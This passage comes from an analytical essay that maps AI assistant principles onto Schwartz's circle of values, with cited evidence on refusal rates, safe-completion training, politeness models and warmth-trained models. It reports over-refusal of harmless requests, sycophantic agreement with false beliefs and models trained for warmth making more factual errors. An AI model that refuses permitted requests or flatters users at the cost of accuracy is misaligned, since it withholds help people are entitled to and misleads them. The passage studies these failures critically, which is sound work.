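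Many refusals of safe requests protect nobody. Llama-3-8B refused to engage with a user who had written only about being proud to be Jewish, saying that its response might seem discriminatory. The model misread the message, and even an assistant that cared only about avoiding harm would have had no reason to refuse. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a way to measure a related mistake, in which a model accepts a request but refuses a paraphrase with the same intent. Correct training labels do not always prevent such errors. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods do little to explain why models trained with them still refuse harmless queries.

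The companies' own figures are much lower. In the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic reports what share of harmful requests its models handled harmlessly and what share of benign requests they refused. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* and *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, repeat Anthropic's figures for later models.

| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Benign requests refused |
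|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | 0.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |

From top to bottom, the models become more reliable at handling harmful requests, and with one exception they also refuse more benign ones. This looks like a very small trade-off, but it may be partly an accident, because Anthropic changed its tests between models and the margins of error for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 overlap. Nearly all of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on harmful requests came from one topic, illegal and controlled substances.

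The evidence from newer models is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless replies and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity requests in a coding tool, it found that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Many cybersecurity requests are dual-use, because defenders and attackers often need the same information.

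### Replies between yes and no

OpenAI's newer method, which it calls safe-completion training, judges the reply instead of the request. For each reply to a safety-related request, one score from 0 to 1 measures how well the reply complies with OpenAI's safety policy, and another measures how helpful it is. The reward for reply *i* is the product of the two:

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety. Some invented numbers show the effect. If a full answer to the fireworks request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, its reward is 0.1. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety also gets 0.1. General guidance that scores 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6, so training favours the guidance. Adding the scores would have given 1.1 to both the full answer and the refusal, and a highly helpful answer could have made up for being dangerous.

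Multiplying the scores still lets greater helpfulness make up for some loss of safety. A reply that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety gets a reward of 0.7, which is more than the fully safe guidance gets. Only a severe violation, with a safety score of 0, removes the reward entirely.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained model on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale when the request was malicious. Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more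 helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

Biology is a harder test because a detailed answer to an ordinary-looking question can be dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the safe-completion model was as safe as the other model and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models and mostly used other models as graders, but human reviewers agreed with the overall result, which makes it fairly convincing. Some of the old trade-off evidently came from forcing models to choose between full compliance and refusal.

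The gain also depends on what counts as help. OpenAI gives credit for indirect helpfulness, including clear reasons for a refusal and alternatives that serve the user's underlying goals and well-being. *PsychoSafe* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports that a prompt based on research into supportive communication improved the quality of refusals by 28.1%. It concludes that helpfulness and preventing harm are not necessarily opposed. But even a considerate refusal withholds what the user requested. The fireworks technician did not get the needed figures from GPT-5, so safe-completion reduced the loss without removing it.

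Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, show a similar partial improvement. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that an earlier safety method made such models refuse most harmful requests but also many benign ones. The paper's own method achieved a better balance, though over-refusal remained a problem in some settings.

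### What the assistant doesn't know

If the assistant knew who was preparing a fireworks display and who was building a bomb, it could give the figures to the first and refuse the second. The fireworks technician goes without the figures only because the assistant cannot tell the two apart. To that extent, the conflict comes from missing information rather than a clash of values.

Suppose that a fraction p of the people who send a request are dangerous, that an answer benefits each of the others by b, and that each dangerous person who gets an answer causes extra harm H. Answering does more good than harm if

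(1 − p)b > pH, or equivalently p < b/(b + H).

Suppose 100,000 people send the request, ten of them are dangerous, b is 1 and H is 50,000. Answering everyone produces a benefit of 99,990 and a harm of 500,000, so the assistant should refuse everyone. Now suppose the assistant can use the context of the conversation to identify a group of 90,000 people, only one of whom is dangerous. Answering this group produces a benefit of 89,999 and a harm of 50,000, so the assistant should answer them and refuse the other 10,000. Nine in ten people now get the information, although the weight the assistant gives to users and to victims has not changed.

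OpenAI uses information about users in roughly this way. According to its *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained the model to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. How well this works depends on how accurate the flags are, since they may miss a cautious attacker or wrongly include a security researcher.

Better information doesn't remove the conflict entirely. In the example, the assistant still refuses 9,991 honest people and answers one dangerous person. Comparing b with H also requires a value judgment, so an assistant that gave strangers more weight would set a lower threshold for p even if it knew the same facts. When the assistant knows that a user wants to hurt someone, the user's wish conflicts completely with the victim's safety, but this conflict is easy to resolve because the victim has much more at stake.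 Most of the hard cases arise when the assistant is unsure whom it is helping.

No study has measured how much of the trade-off better methods could remove, and the available tests differ too much to combine into one figure. The best models now show very little of the trade-off when a request is plainly safe or plainly harmful. A real trade-off remains for dual-use requests, because withholding dangerous detail also withholds it from people with good reasons to ask.

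### Where else the principles could go

Helpfulness is usually placed under benevolence and harmlessness under universalism. But developers and researchers use each word for several things, which belong in different parts of the circle.

Helpfulness could be any of the following:

- **Benevolence**, if the assistant helps out of care for the user. OpenAI's indirect helpfulness fits this placement, as does the item "helpful" in Schwartz's survey.
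- **Conformity**, if being helpful means doing as one is told. The survey item "obedient" belongs to the part of conformity that concerns compliance with rules and obligations.
- **Achievement**, if being helpful means performing well. The item "capable" belongs here, although in 2012 Schwartz and colleagues narrowed achievement to being judged successful by others and dropped competence from the definition. A preference model's score is literally a judgment of success by others, but a score used in training need not become a motive.
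- **Self-direction**, if the assistant's purpose is to let users act as they choose. This is the least natural placement, because Schwartz defines self-direction as freedom to determine one's own actions, and here the freedom belongs to somebody else.

An example from *Safe RLHF* (2023) supports the second and third placements. The researchers had annotators rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, they expected the more dangerous reply to rank higher for helpfulness because it followed the instruction more completely and was better structured. These qualities have little to do with anyone's welfare.

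Harmlessness could fall under universalism (protecting everyone) or interpersonal conformity (not upsetting or harming others). It could also fall under societal security when it protects society's stability, as in refusals to help with biological weapons. The harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues mix these values, since crowdworkers tried to get the model to use toxic language and to help with crimes. The refusal to discuss being proud to be Jewish looks most like interpersonal conformity, because the model's stated reason was that it might seem offensive.

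The table shows the distance between the two principles under each combination, measured on the 19-value version of the circle. The values are assumed to be equally spaced, so each step is about 19 degrees.

| Helpfulness as | Harmlessness as universalism (concern) | Harmlessness as interpersonal conformity | Harmlessness as societal security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (caring) | 38° | 38° | 95° |
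| Conformity (rules) | 95° | 19° | 38° |
| Achievement | 133° | 152° | 95° |
| Self-direction (action) | 76° | 152° | 152° |

In four of the twelve combinations, helpfulness and harmlessness are at least 133 degrees apart, which predicts clear opposition. Helpfulness counts as achievement or self-direction in all four. In another four, the two principles are roughly at a right angle, where the cosine rule predicts almost no relation. In the remaining four, they are close together on the circle.

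The table leaves out the possibility that harmlessness is itself compliance with rules. When o3 refused the blunter version of the fireworks request, its written reasoning was that the policy required it to refuse. If that reflects how the model works, helpfulness could be obedience to the user and harmlessness obedience to the developer. The two would then occupy the same point on the circle but still conflict whenever the user and the developer wanted different things.

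These alternatives suggest another explanation for the success of safe-completion training. Helpfulness is about 95 degrees from universalism if it means obeying the user, but only 38 degrees if it means caring for the user. OpenAI moved its measure of helpfulness towards care by giving credit for indirect help, and the conflict shrank. The circle would predict this, but so would common sense, since offering a good alternative is easier to reconcile with safety than giving the dangerous details a user demands.

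### Near and distant beneficiaries

On the usual placement, the conflict is between the user, who is present and asking for help, and possible victims, who are strangers and will never take part in the conversation. Neighbouring values can conflict in this way, as when the manager must choose between a loyal friend and a better-qualified stranger. This reading fits the fireworks request well.

Helpfulness fits benevolence less well once one considers everyone who sends the same request. An assistant that answers a dual-use question in one conversation will usually answer it in thousands of others, so its behaviour works like a policy. The people who benefit, such as fireworks technicians, are then strangers to the assistant, as are the possible victims. Weighing one group of strangers against another is a conflict within universalism. Schwartz's definition of benevolence covers people with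 whom one has frequent contact, and most users have no such relationship with an assistant, however friendly the conversation.

The near-against-distant reading also cannot cover every refusal. When a user asks how to harm themselves, the person who wants the information is also the person at risk, so nobody distant is involved. When a model refuses a harmless request because it contains an alarming word, nobody benefits. The reading therefore describes many dual-use requests well, but not the whole conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

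The training results pose another problem, because if both principles came from concern for other people, strengthening one should have strengthened the other at least a little. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, however, models trained only to be helpful became much easier to provoke into harmful replies. Most likely, the training taught them to produce the replies that crowdworkers picked rather than to care about anyone, and the helpfulness data contained few situations in which the more helpful reply would have hurt a third party.

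### Choosing a placement after the fact

One objection is that the circle predicts nothing here, because its defender has twelve combinations to choose from and can find a placement that fits any result. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, the defender can call them achievement and interpersonal conformity, which lie almost opposite each other. If they turn out to be compatible, the defender can return to benevolence and universalism.

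The objection is sound against anyone who chooses a placement because of the conflict it is supposed to explain, but not against a placement that rests on other evidence. The survey item "helpful", which is much older than AI assistants, gives some evidence for the usual placement of helpfulness, but there is no such item for harmlessness.

A modest improvement would be for people who know Schwartz's theory to place each principle on the circle from its written definition, without being told which principles conflict. They then couldn't choose placements to fit the known conflicts, but the placements would still be based on the wording of the principles rather than on how assistants behave.

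Behaviour is better evidence when two placements predict different actions. If helpfulness is obedience, an assistant should carry out an instruction even when it does the user no good. If it is benevolence, the assistant should at least raise the problem. If it is achievement, the assistant should be reluctant to send the user to a better source, because someone else would get the credit. For harmlessness, researchers could compare a polite reply that endangers strangers with a rude one that endangers nobody. An assistant guided by universalism should avoid the first, while one guided by interpersonal conformity should object more to the second.

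A stronger method would locate each principle by its relations with all the other values. Researchers would measure how much priority many models give to each of Schwartz's values and to helpfulness, then correlate helpfulness with each value. On the cosine rule, the correlation with a value at angle θ should be

r(θ) = A cos(θ − φ),

where φ is the position of helpfulness on the circle and A is the strength of the pattern. There are only two unknowns and at least ten correlations, so the data can fail to fit, in which case helpfulness has no clear place on the circle. If they do fit, researchers can find the position of harmlessness in the same way. They must leave the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness out of both calculations and use it only as the final test.

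The method needs priorities inferred from models' choices, because models' statements about their values are a poor guide to what they choose. Chiu and colleagues inferred the priorities of more than 20 models from dilemmas in which each action served different values. They also collected stated priorities for two of the models. The stated and inferred rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models gave privacy a low priority when asked, for example, but it ranked first in their choices. The inferred rankings were also more consistent than the stated ones.

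Their categories are not Schwartz's, so someone would have to repeat the work with his values and with dilemmas that do more than set helpfulness against harmlessness. If helpfulness then came out near benevolence and harmlessness near universalism, but models that ranked one high tended to rank the other low, the circle's prediction would be wrong. Its defenders could not explain the error by assigning the principles to different places on the circle.

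## Honest against kind

Honesty and kindness pose a harder problem for the circle than helpfulness and harmlessness do. The usual placement puts both under benevolence, so almost no distance separates them. The contrast between near and distant people can't explain the conflict either, because the same person asked for the truth and would like some kindness.

### Four replies to a proud writer

Suppose a woman has spent three years writing a novel. She shows an AI assistant the first chapter, says how proud she is of it, and asks whether it is ready to send to literary agents. The setting is vivid, but the dialogue is wooden and very little happens. The assistant could reply in at least four ways.

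| Reply | What she will believe | How she will feel |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the chapter brilliant and tells her to send it | The chapter is ready | Delighted |
| Praises the setting and mentions nothing else | The chapter is probably ready | Pleased |
| Praises the setting, then explains that the chapter is not ready and which two changes would help most | The chapter needs work, and she knows where to start | Disappointed, perhaps also encouraged |
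| Calls the chapter dull and the dialogue bad | The chapter needs work | Hurt |

The first reply is a lie. *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) defines lies as false statements intended to mislead another person. The second reply is not a lie by this definition, because everything in it is true. It still misleads her, since she asked whether the chapter was ready and will assume that the reply would have mentioned any serious fault. If she had asked only whether the setting was convincing, the same reply would have been honest.

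The third and fourth replies give the same verdict, and the gentler one is also more informative, so a reply can be kind in manner without being less honest. The verdict itself conflicts with kindness, because "not ready" isn't the news she hoped for, however it is worded. If the chapter had been good, praise would have been both honest and kind.

### When people lie to help

People face the same difficulty with one another. In her dissertation, *Navigating the Tension Between Benevolence and Honesty*, the psychologist Emma Levine writes that people sometimes cannot be both completely honest and completely kind, for example when they give negative feedback or deliver a terminal prognosis. Levine and Schweitzer cite a study in which over 55% of doctors described prognoses more positively than the facts warranted, and over 10% explicitly lied to patients.

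Most earlier research on lying missed this conflict because it studied lies that people tell for their own gain, such as cheating on taxes. In those cases the honest act is also the unselfish one. *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) makes the same criticism, and Levine (2020) notes that people typically conflate honesty with benevolence. Schwartz's survey may have a similar problem, because someone who rates "honest" may be thinking of returning a lost wallet, which is both honest and kind. The item could then sit close to "helpful" on the map even if the two often conflict in harder cases.

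To separate honesty from unselfishness, Levine and Maurice Schweitzer studied prosocial lies, which are lies told to benefit the person who hears them. In their first experiment, a sender learned that a random number was 4 and reported a number to a receiver, who then guessed the random number. If the receiver guessed correctly, the sender got $2 and the receiver nothing. If the receiver guessed wrongly, the sender got $1.75 and the receiver $1. Receivers did not know the payoffs and usually believed the message, so a sender could give up 25 cents to get the receiver a dollar, but only by lying.

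The researchers told 196 participants about a sender who had either lied or told the truth, and asked them to rate the sender from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Sender who lied to help | Sender who told the truth and kept more |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | 5.03 | 4.30 |
| Benevolence | 5.36 | 3.98 |
| Honesty | 3.50 | 5.06 |

Participants thus considered the liar less honest but a better person. In another experiment they still disapproved of lies that helped nobody, so honesty mattered to them in itself. They approved of lies that helped the receiver, whether or not the sender lost anything by telling them.

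The ratings also allow a rough check on how closely people connect kindness and honesty. Across all participants, ratings of benevolence and honesty correlated at only 0.10, but the experiment lowered this figure by comparing a kind liar with an unkind truth-teller. An approximate correction, using the averages and standard deviations that Levine and Schweitzer report and assuming two groups of equal size, gives a correlation of about 0.45 among people who judged the same sender. Participants who thought a sender kinder than others did also tended to think that sender more honest, although the game had forced the sender to choose between the two.

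Some of this may be a halo effect, in which people who like someone rate all of that person's qualities more highly. Participants were also judging a stranger rather than describing their own values. Even so, the result is a small example of two qualities that correlate across people's judgments although they conflict in the choice itself.

The game differs from the writer's case because the receiver could only lose money by believing the truth, whereas the writer can use it to improve her book. According to a summary of Levine's later studies by the business school Chicago Booth, participants approved of lying more when the truth seemed less valuable and more harmful. Many found it acceptable to lie to someone who was emotionally fragile or near death, or about something the person could no longer control. They also thought lying was more ethical when it helped someone concentrate on something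 important.

By these standards, a false compliment would be hard to defend while the writer can still revise. It would be easier to defend if she had already printed the book or were about to read the chapter aloud to an audience.

Even lies that people approve of can damage trust. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial Lies*, distinguished trust in a person's good intentions from trust in their integrity, which includes believing what they say. According to the abstract, which the podcast Article to Audio reprints, prosocial lies increased the first and damaged the second. The writer may still enjoy the company of a friend who always praises her work, but she will learn to ask somebody else whether a chapter is ready. Losing trust in its integrity is presumably the greater problem for an assistant that people consult mainly for information.

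### Informing, sparing feelings and looking good

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned this trade-off into a mathematical model. In their main example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann privately thinks it deserves between zero and three hearts. She can call it terrible, bad, good or amazing, or use the negative of any of these, such as "not bad". The model assigns each phrase a total value for Ann:

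U = ω₁I + ω₂S + ω₃P − C.

I is how well the phrase informs Bob, measured as the logarithm of the probability that he will guess Ann's real opinion. S is how good the phrase makes him feel, measured as the number of hearts he will think the poem deserves. P is how well the phrase makes Ann come across to him as she wants to, for instance as both honest and kind. C is a small penalty for longer phrases. The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ represent how much Ann cares about each goal. The higher a phrase's total, the more likely she is to choose it, though she does not always choose the highest.

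A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the weights change the answer. Leave out P and C, and let φ be the weight on informing, so that

U = φI + (1 − φ)S.

Suppose the poem deserves zero hearts. If Ann calls it terrible, Bob gives zero hearts a probability of 0.8 and expects 0.2 hearts. If she calls it "not amazing", he considers zero, one and two hearts equally likely. If she calls it amazing, he gives zero hearts a probability of 0.01 and expects 2.88.

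| Phrase | I | S | U if φ = 0.7 | U if φ = 0.4 | U if φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | −0.22 | 0.2 | **−0.10** | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| "Not amazing" | −1.10 | 1.0 | −0.47 | **0.16** | 0.58 |
| "Amazing" | −4.61 | 2.88 | −2.36 | −0.11 | **1.38** |

A speaker who mainly wants to inform gives the blunt answer, and one who mainly wants to please tells a white lie. A speaker who balances the two goals chooses a vague phrase, which conveys some of the truth and partly spares Bob's feelings. If the poem deserved three hearts, "amazing" would be the best phrase for both goals, so their relative weights would hardly matter.

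A vague phrase also lets the speaker appear both honest and kind. If Ann calls a terrible poem "not amazing", Bob can tell that she is trying to be truthful without hurting him. Yoon and colleagues worked out which phrases each goal would favour alone, and only the goal of appearing both honest and kind favoured indirect ones. The full model with all three goals predicted people's choices better than versions with fewer.

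This third goal is concern for one's reputation, so the human conflict is less internal to benevolence than it first appears. One of the 19 values that Schwartz and colleagues distinguished is face, defined as gaining security and power by maintaining one's public image and avoiding humiliation. It lies between power and security, roughly 133 degrees from caring if the values are equally spaced. A speaker who says "not amazing" to protect Bob acts out of benevolence, but one who says it so that Bob will think well of her is motivated at least partly by face.

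*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the people in Yoon's experiment, the wish to give a certain impression received about half of the total weight, from 0.44 when they were trying to be kind to 0.62 when they were trying to be informative. Participants who were trying to be both tended to describe something really bad indirectly, for example by calling a one-star cake "not amazing".

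Murthy and colleagues then gave similar situations to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and estimated the same weights from their choices. By default, the reasoning versions gave more weight to appearing informative rather than kind than the versions without reasoning did. The difference was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 (kind) to 1 (informative). But for OpenAI and Google the comparison was between different models, so something other than reasoning may have caused part of the difference.

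The researchers also proposed that a sycophantic speaker, one who tells people what they want to hear, would put a high weight on appearing kind but low weights on informing listeners and on actually making them feel good. All three companies' models showed this pattern when the researchers told them to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. Their behaviour also changed more than people's did under comparable instructions. The experiment doesn't show how sycophantic the models are without such instructions, but it does suggest that a model told to be nice can resemble a person concerned with appearances more than one concerned for the listener.

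In a separate test, Murthy and colleagues trained small open models on two sets of preference data. Models trained on Anthropic's data for helpful and harmless assistants gave more weight to the listener's feelings, while models trained on data that rewarded truthfulness and following instructions gave more weight to informing them. The starting model still seemed to matter more than the data.

The main limitation of this research is the short list of phrases. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) points out that existing models mostly explain how people choose among a few fixed options, not the many strategies they use when they can say anything. Zhao found that language models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced the key effects of the earlier politeness research. But none of the eight phrases in that research resembles the third reply to the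 writer, which gives an unwelcome verdict and a way to improve the chapter. A speaker limited to adjectives can only be vague or blunt, so these experiments may make the conflict look sharper than it is in real conversation.

### Training models to sound warm

The most direct evidence on assistants comes from an experiment in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026). The researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user. They instructed GPT-4o to keep the meaning and the facts the same. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies.

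They then compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors on all four tasks, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

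For some tests, the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and suggest that it is London.

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

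A conflict between honesty and kindness fits only some of these results. A correct answer to a plain factual question would upset nobody, so the 7.43-point loss of accuracy on those questions spared no one's feelings. The conflict could explain only the further errors when users were sad or mistaken, about four points in each case. The wrong answers also may not be dishonest, because the tests cannot show whether a model had the right answer and withheld it.

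The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models explain that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing an "interesting response" to a heart attack, a friendly reply that could be fatal.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, which suggests that the training affected accuracy without weakening harmlessness. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

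The most useful check was to train three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations did not by itself make models less accurate. Instructing models to be warm also made them less accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of training them to be warm.

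Together, these checks make it likely that the warm style caused most of the errors. It is less certain how far the finding extends to current assistants, because the five models date from 2024 and large developers use more elaborate training methods. Ibrahim and colleagues tested questions with clear answers, whereas the quality of a manuscript is partly a matter of judgment. They suggest that examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, might teach a model to be both warm and accurate, but nobody yet knows how well this would work.

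The experiment may not count against the circle, because of how it defines warmth. If warmth and honesty were both benevolence, warmth training should have made models at least as honest as before, much as compatible values rose together in Maio and colleagues' experiment. But Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions. This is close to the third goal in the politeness model, which is about the impression one gives. A model can learn to sound well-intentioned without learning what a well-intentioned person would do.

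Sycophancy also occurs where kindness is a poor explanation. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* cites a finding that models become much worse at simple arithmetic when the user claims that 1 + 1 = 956446. Hardly anyone would be hurt by being corrected on this, so a model that agrees with the user is not sparing anyone's feelings. The paper describes sycophancy as a possible result of taking helpfulness to an extreme, because assuming the user is right can make a reply look more helpful.

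### Care or avoidance of upset

"Kind" can describe two motives that often lead to the same behaviour. Someone may comfort the writer because they want her to be well, or because they want to avoid a scene. The first motive is the caring part of benevolence. The second is interpersonal conformity, which Schwartz and colleagues say is primarily a wish to avoid negative social reactions, although it also makes people consider what others want.

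An assistant has no friendships to protect, so it is unclear what it would have to fear from a negative reaction. The closest counterpart is in training, where replies that people dislike receive low scores. If people dislike being contradicted, training will favour replies that don't contradict them, whatever the effect on the user. The model would then behave as if it valued interpersonal conformity, whether or not it has anything like that motive.

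Honesty has several possible placements as well:

- **Caring**, where the survey item "honest (genuine, sincere)" belongs.
- **Dependability**, if being honest means being someone whom others can trust. This includes loyalty to friends, however, and a loyal friend might praise the chapter to everyone.
- **Conformity to rules**, if the assistant tells the truth because a rule forbids lying. Levine and Schweitzer treat honesty in a similar way, as part of a morality of justice and rules that they distinguish from a morality of care.
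- **Self-direction of thought**, if honesty means forming one's own judgment and keeping to it. This fits cases in which a model has to resist a user's mistake. But Schwartz and colleagues define the value as the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities, and a person can do that without telling anyone the truth.

The table gives the distances on the 19-value circle, again assuming equal spacing. It includes face as a third value that kindness could correspond to, to cover replies that serve mainly to make the speaker look kind.

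| Honesty as | Kindness as caring | Kindness as interpersonal conformity | Kindness as face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0° | 38° | 133° |
| Dependability | 19° | 57° | 152° |
| Conformity to rules | 57° | 19° | 76° |
| Self-direction of thought | 95° | 133° | 133° |

The circle predicts opposition in none of the four rows if we place kindness under caring, but strong opposition in three of them if we place it under face. As with helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing between these placements requires evidence beyond whether they predict the conflict.

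The results with sad users provide some evidence about kindness. Someone who cares about a sad friend with a medical question will take particular trouble to get the facts right, because the friend has enough to deal with already, while someone who mainly wants to avoid upsetting the friend will be more reluctant to contradict anything they say. The warm models became less accurate when users were sad, which fits avoiding upset better than it fits care. Murthy and colleagues' pattern for sycophancy, a high weight on appearing kind and a low weight on the listener's actual feelings, suggests a concern for face. Neither result settles what models are like inside, but both suggest that the kindness that conflicts with honesty in these experiments is not benevolence.

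Researchers could separate the motives more directly by giving an assistant the same chapter twice, once from a user who wrote it and once from a user who found it online. Care for the author might change the tone of the reply and the order of its points, but it should not change the verdict on whether the chapter is ready. If the verdict improves when the user is the author, the assistant is avoiding upset. The test could also mention that the author will pay a large fee to publish the chapter the next day. This makes the truth more valuable to her, so an assistant guided by care should state its doubts more clearly, while one guided by interpersonal conformity would have no such reason.

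The evidence about people is different, because a wish to avoid upsetting the receiver can't explain the prosocial lie in the number game. The receiver did not know the payoffs and had no reason to be upset by either message. The sender who lied also gave up money, so the natural explanation is care for the receiver. Care and honesty conflicted here, and participants recognised both.

But the honesty in this game was probably not also a form of care. The true message benefited only the sender, so someone who sent it for a moral reason must have had a reason other than the receiver's welfare, perhaps respect for a rule or a wish to be someone whose word others can rely on. Honesty can therefore come from care in ordinary cases, where the truth is useful, but require another motive when it is not. A principle that people follow for different reasons may not fit at a single point on the circle.

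### The writer's long-term good

In most cases like the writer's, the conflict largely disappears if kindness means concern for how her life goes and not only for how she feels today. Hearing about the dialogue now lets her fix it before she sends out the chapter, when she might otherwise collect thirty rejections without learning why. Whenever the truth does her more good later than the distress it causes, the honest reply is also the kinder one. Gentle wording reduces the distress without reducing the good, so kindness still affects how the assistant puts things.

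The conflict remains where the truth is of little use. If the writer has printed the book and only wants to enjoy having finished it, g is close to zero and d may be large. The same is true of some cases in which participants approved of lying, such as when a dying person can no longer do anything about the matter. A caring person has a real reason to lie in these cases, and an assistant with a strict rule against lying will sometimes have to be less kind than that person would be.

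Comfort is part of what people mean by "kind", so a friend who cared only about the writer's future would not be fully kind. The calculation includes comfort, since d measures its loss, but other considerations can outweigh comfort today. One could fairly object that this removes the conflict only by redefining kindness, but the definition also has support outside AI, because Schwartz defines benevolence by people's welfare, which is broader than their mood.

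An assistant has a further reason for honesty, because it answers many writers and its praise is only useful if it does not praise everyone. Suppose that one first chapter in five is ready, and that the assistant praises all of these. If it praises a fraction q of the others, the probability that a chapter it praises is actually ready is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q).

With q = 0, praise is completely reliable. If the assistant flatters half of the writers whose chapters are not ready, the probability that a praised chapter is ready falls to one in three. If it flatters all of them, the probability is one in five, and the writer learns nothing from praise. Each false compliment may please the person who receives it, but the habit deprives good writers of encouragement they could have believed. It also harms the same woman later, when her chapter is ready and the assistant cannot convince her.

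This argument is weaker for omissions, since a reply that leaves something out need not be false, and timing can make the omission harmless. If the writer is about to read the chapter to her family and has no time to change it, the assistant can praise the setting, which deserves it, and offer to go through the rest tomorrow. Like people with competing values, it can serve both principles at different times, provided that she comes back and that it doesn't tell her tonight that the chapter is ready.

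## User autonomy against protection

The circle should predict the conflict between autonomy and protection because they usually sit apart on it, whereas the principles in the two conflicts examined so far usually sit side by side. Respecting a user's right to decide resembles self-direction, while keeping people safe or within the rules resembles security and conformity, which are on the far side of the circle.

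### Cashing out a pension

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) wrote several hundred requests that set two principles against each other. In one, an adult has decided to cash out an entire 401(k), an American retirement account, to buy a food truck, and asks for the withdrawal letter and a launch plan. The plan is legal but risky. Early withdrawals usually incur a 10% penalty on top of income tax, so someone who takes out $100,000 and pays tax at 22% keeps $68,000, and loses that too if the business fails.

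Pointing this out is consistent with autonomy, which Che and Wu define as "preserving user agency and informed choice", because a user who knows about the missing $32,000 can make a better-informed choice. Autonomy and protection conflict only when the user understands the cost and still wants the letter, since writing it would respect the user's decision but refusing would protect their savings.

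Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the assistant should write what a user asks for even if it puts the user's own savings at risk. OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and it ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and last a set of guidelines that context can override. The top rules mostly forbid contributing to catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the ranking itself, and losing one's own savings is none of these. The assistant may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but the user makes the decision.

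The answer can change with small details of the case. If a pension provider runs the assistant and has told it not to help with early withdrawals, the provider's instruction takes priority over the user's. The user's age also matters, because OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the 18 August 2026 update dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and candour about the assistant's limits, so the rules for an adult with a food truck have probably not changed much.

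The circle predicts this conflict more strongly for some kinds of protection than for others. On the 19-value circle with equal spacing, freedom of action is 133 degrees from personal security and 171 degrees from conformity to rules. The pension provider's ban is a rule, so its conflict with user autonomy fits the prediction well. But an assistant that worries about the user's retirement is protecting the user's welfare, which looks more like the caring part of benevolence. Here the circle predicts little either way. Caring is 114 degrees from freedom of action on the 19-value circle, and benevolence is only 72 degrees from self-direction on the ten-value circle.

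Since the freedom is the user's, the assistant's own motive may be closer to tolerance than to self-direction. Tolerance is the part of universalism that borders on self-direction. The conflict with security stays about the same, because tolerance is 171 degrees from personal security, almost directly opposite it on the circle.

### Where the rules run out

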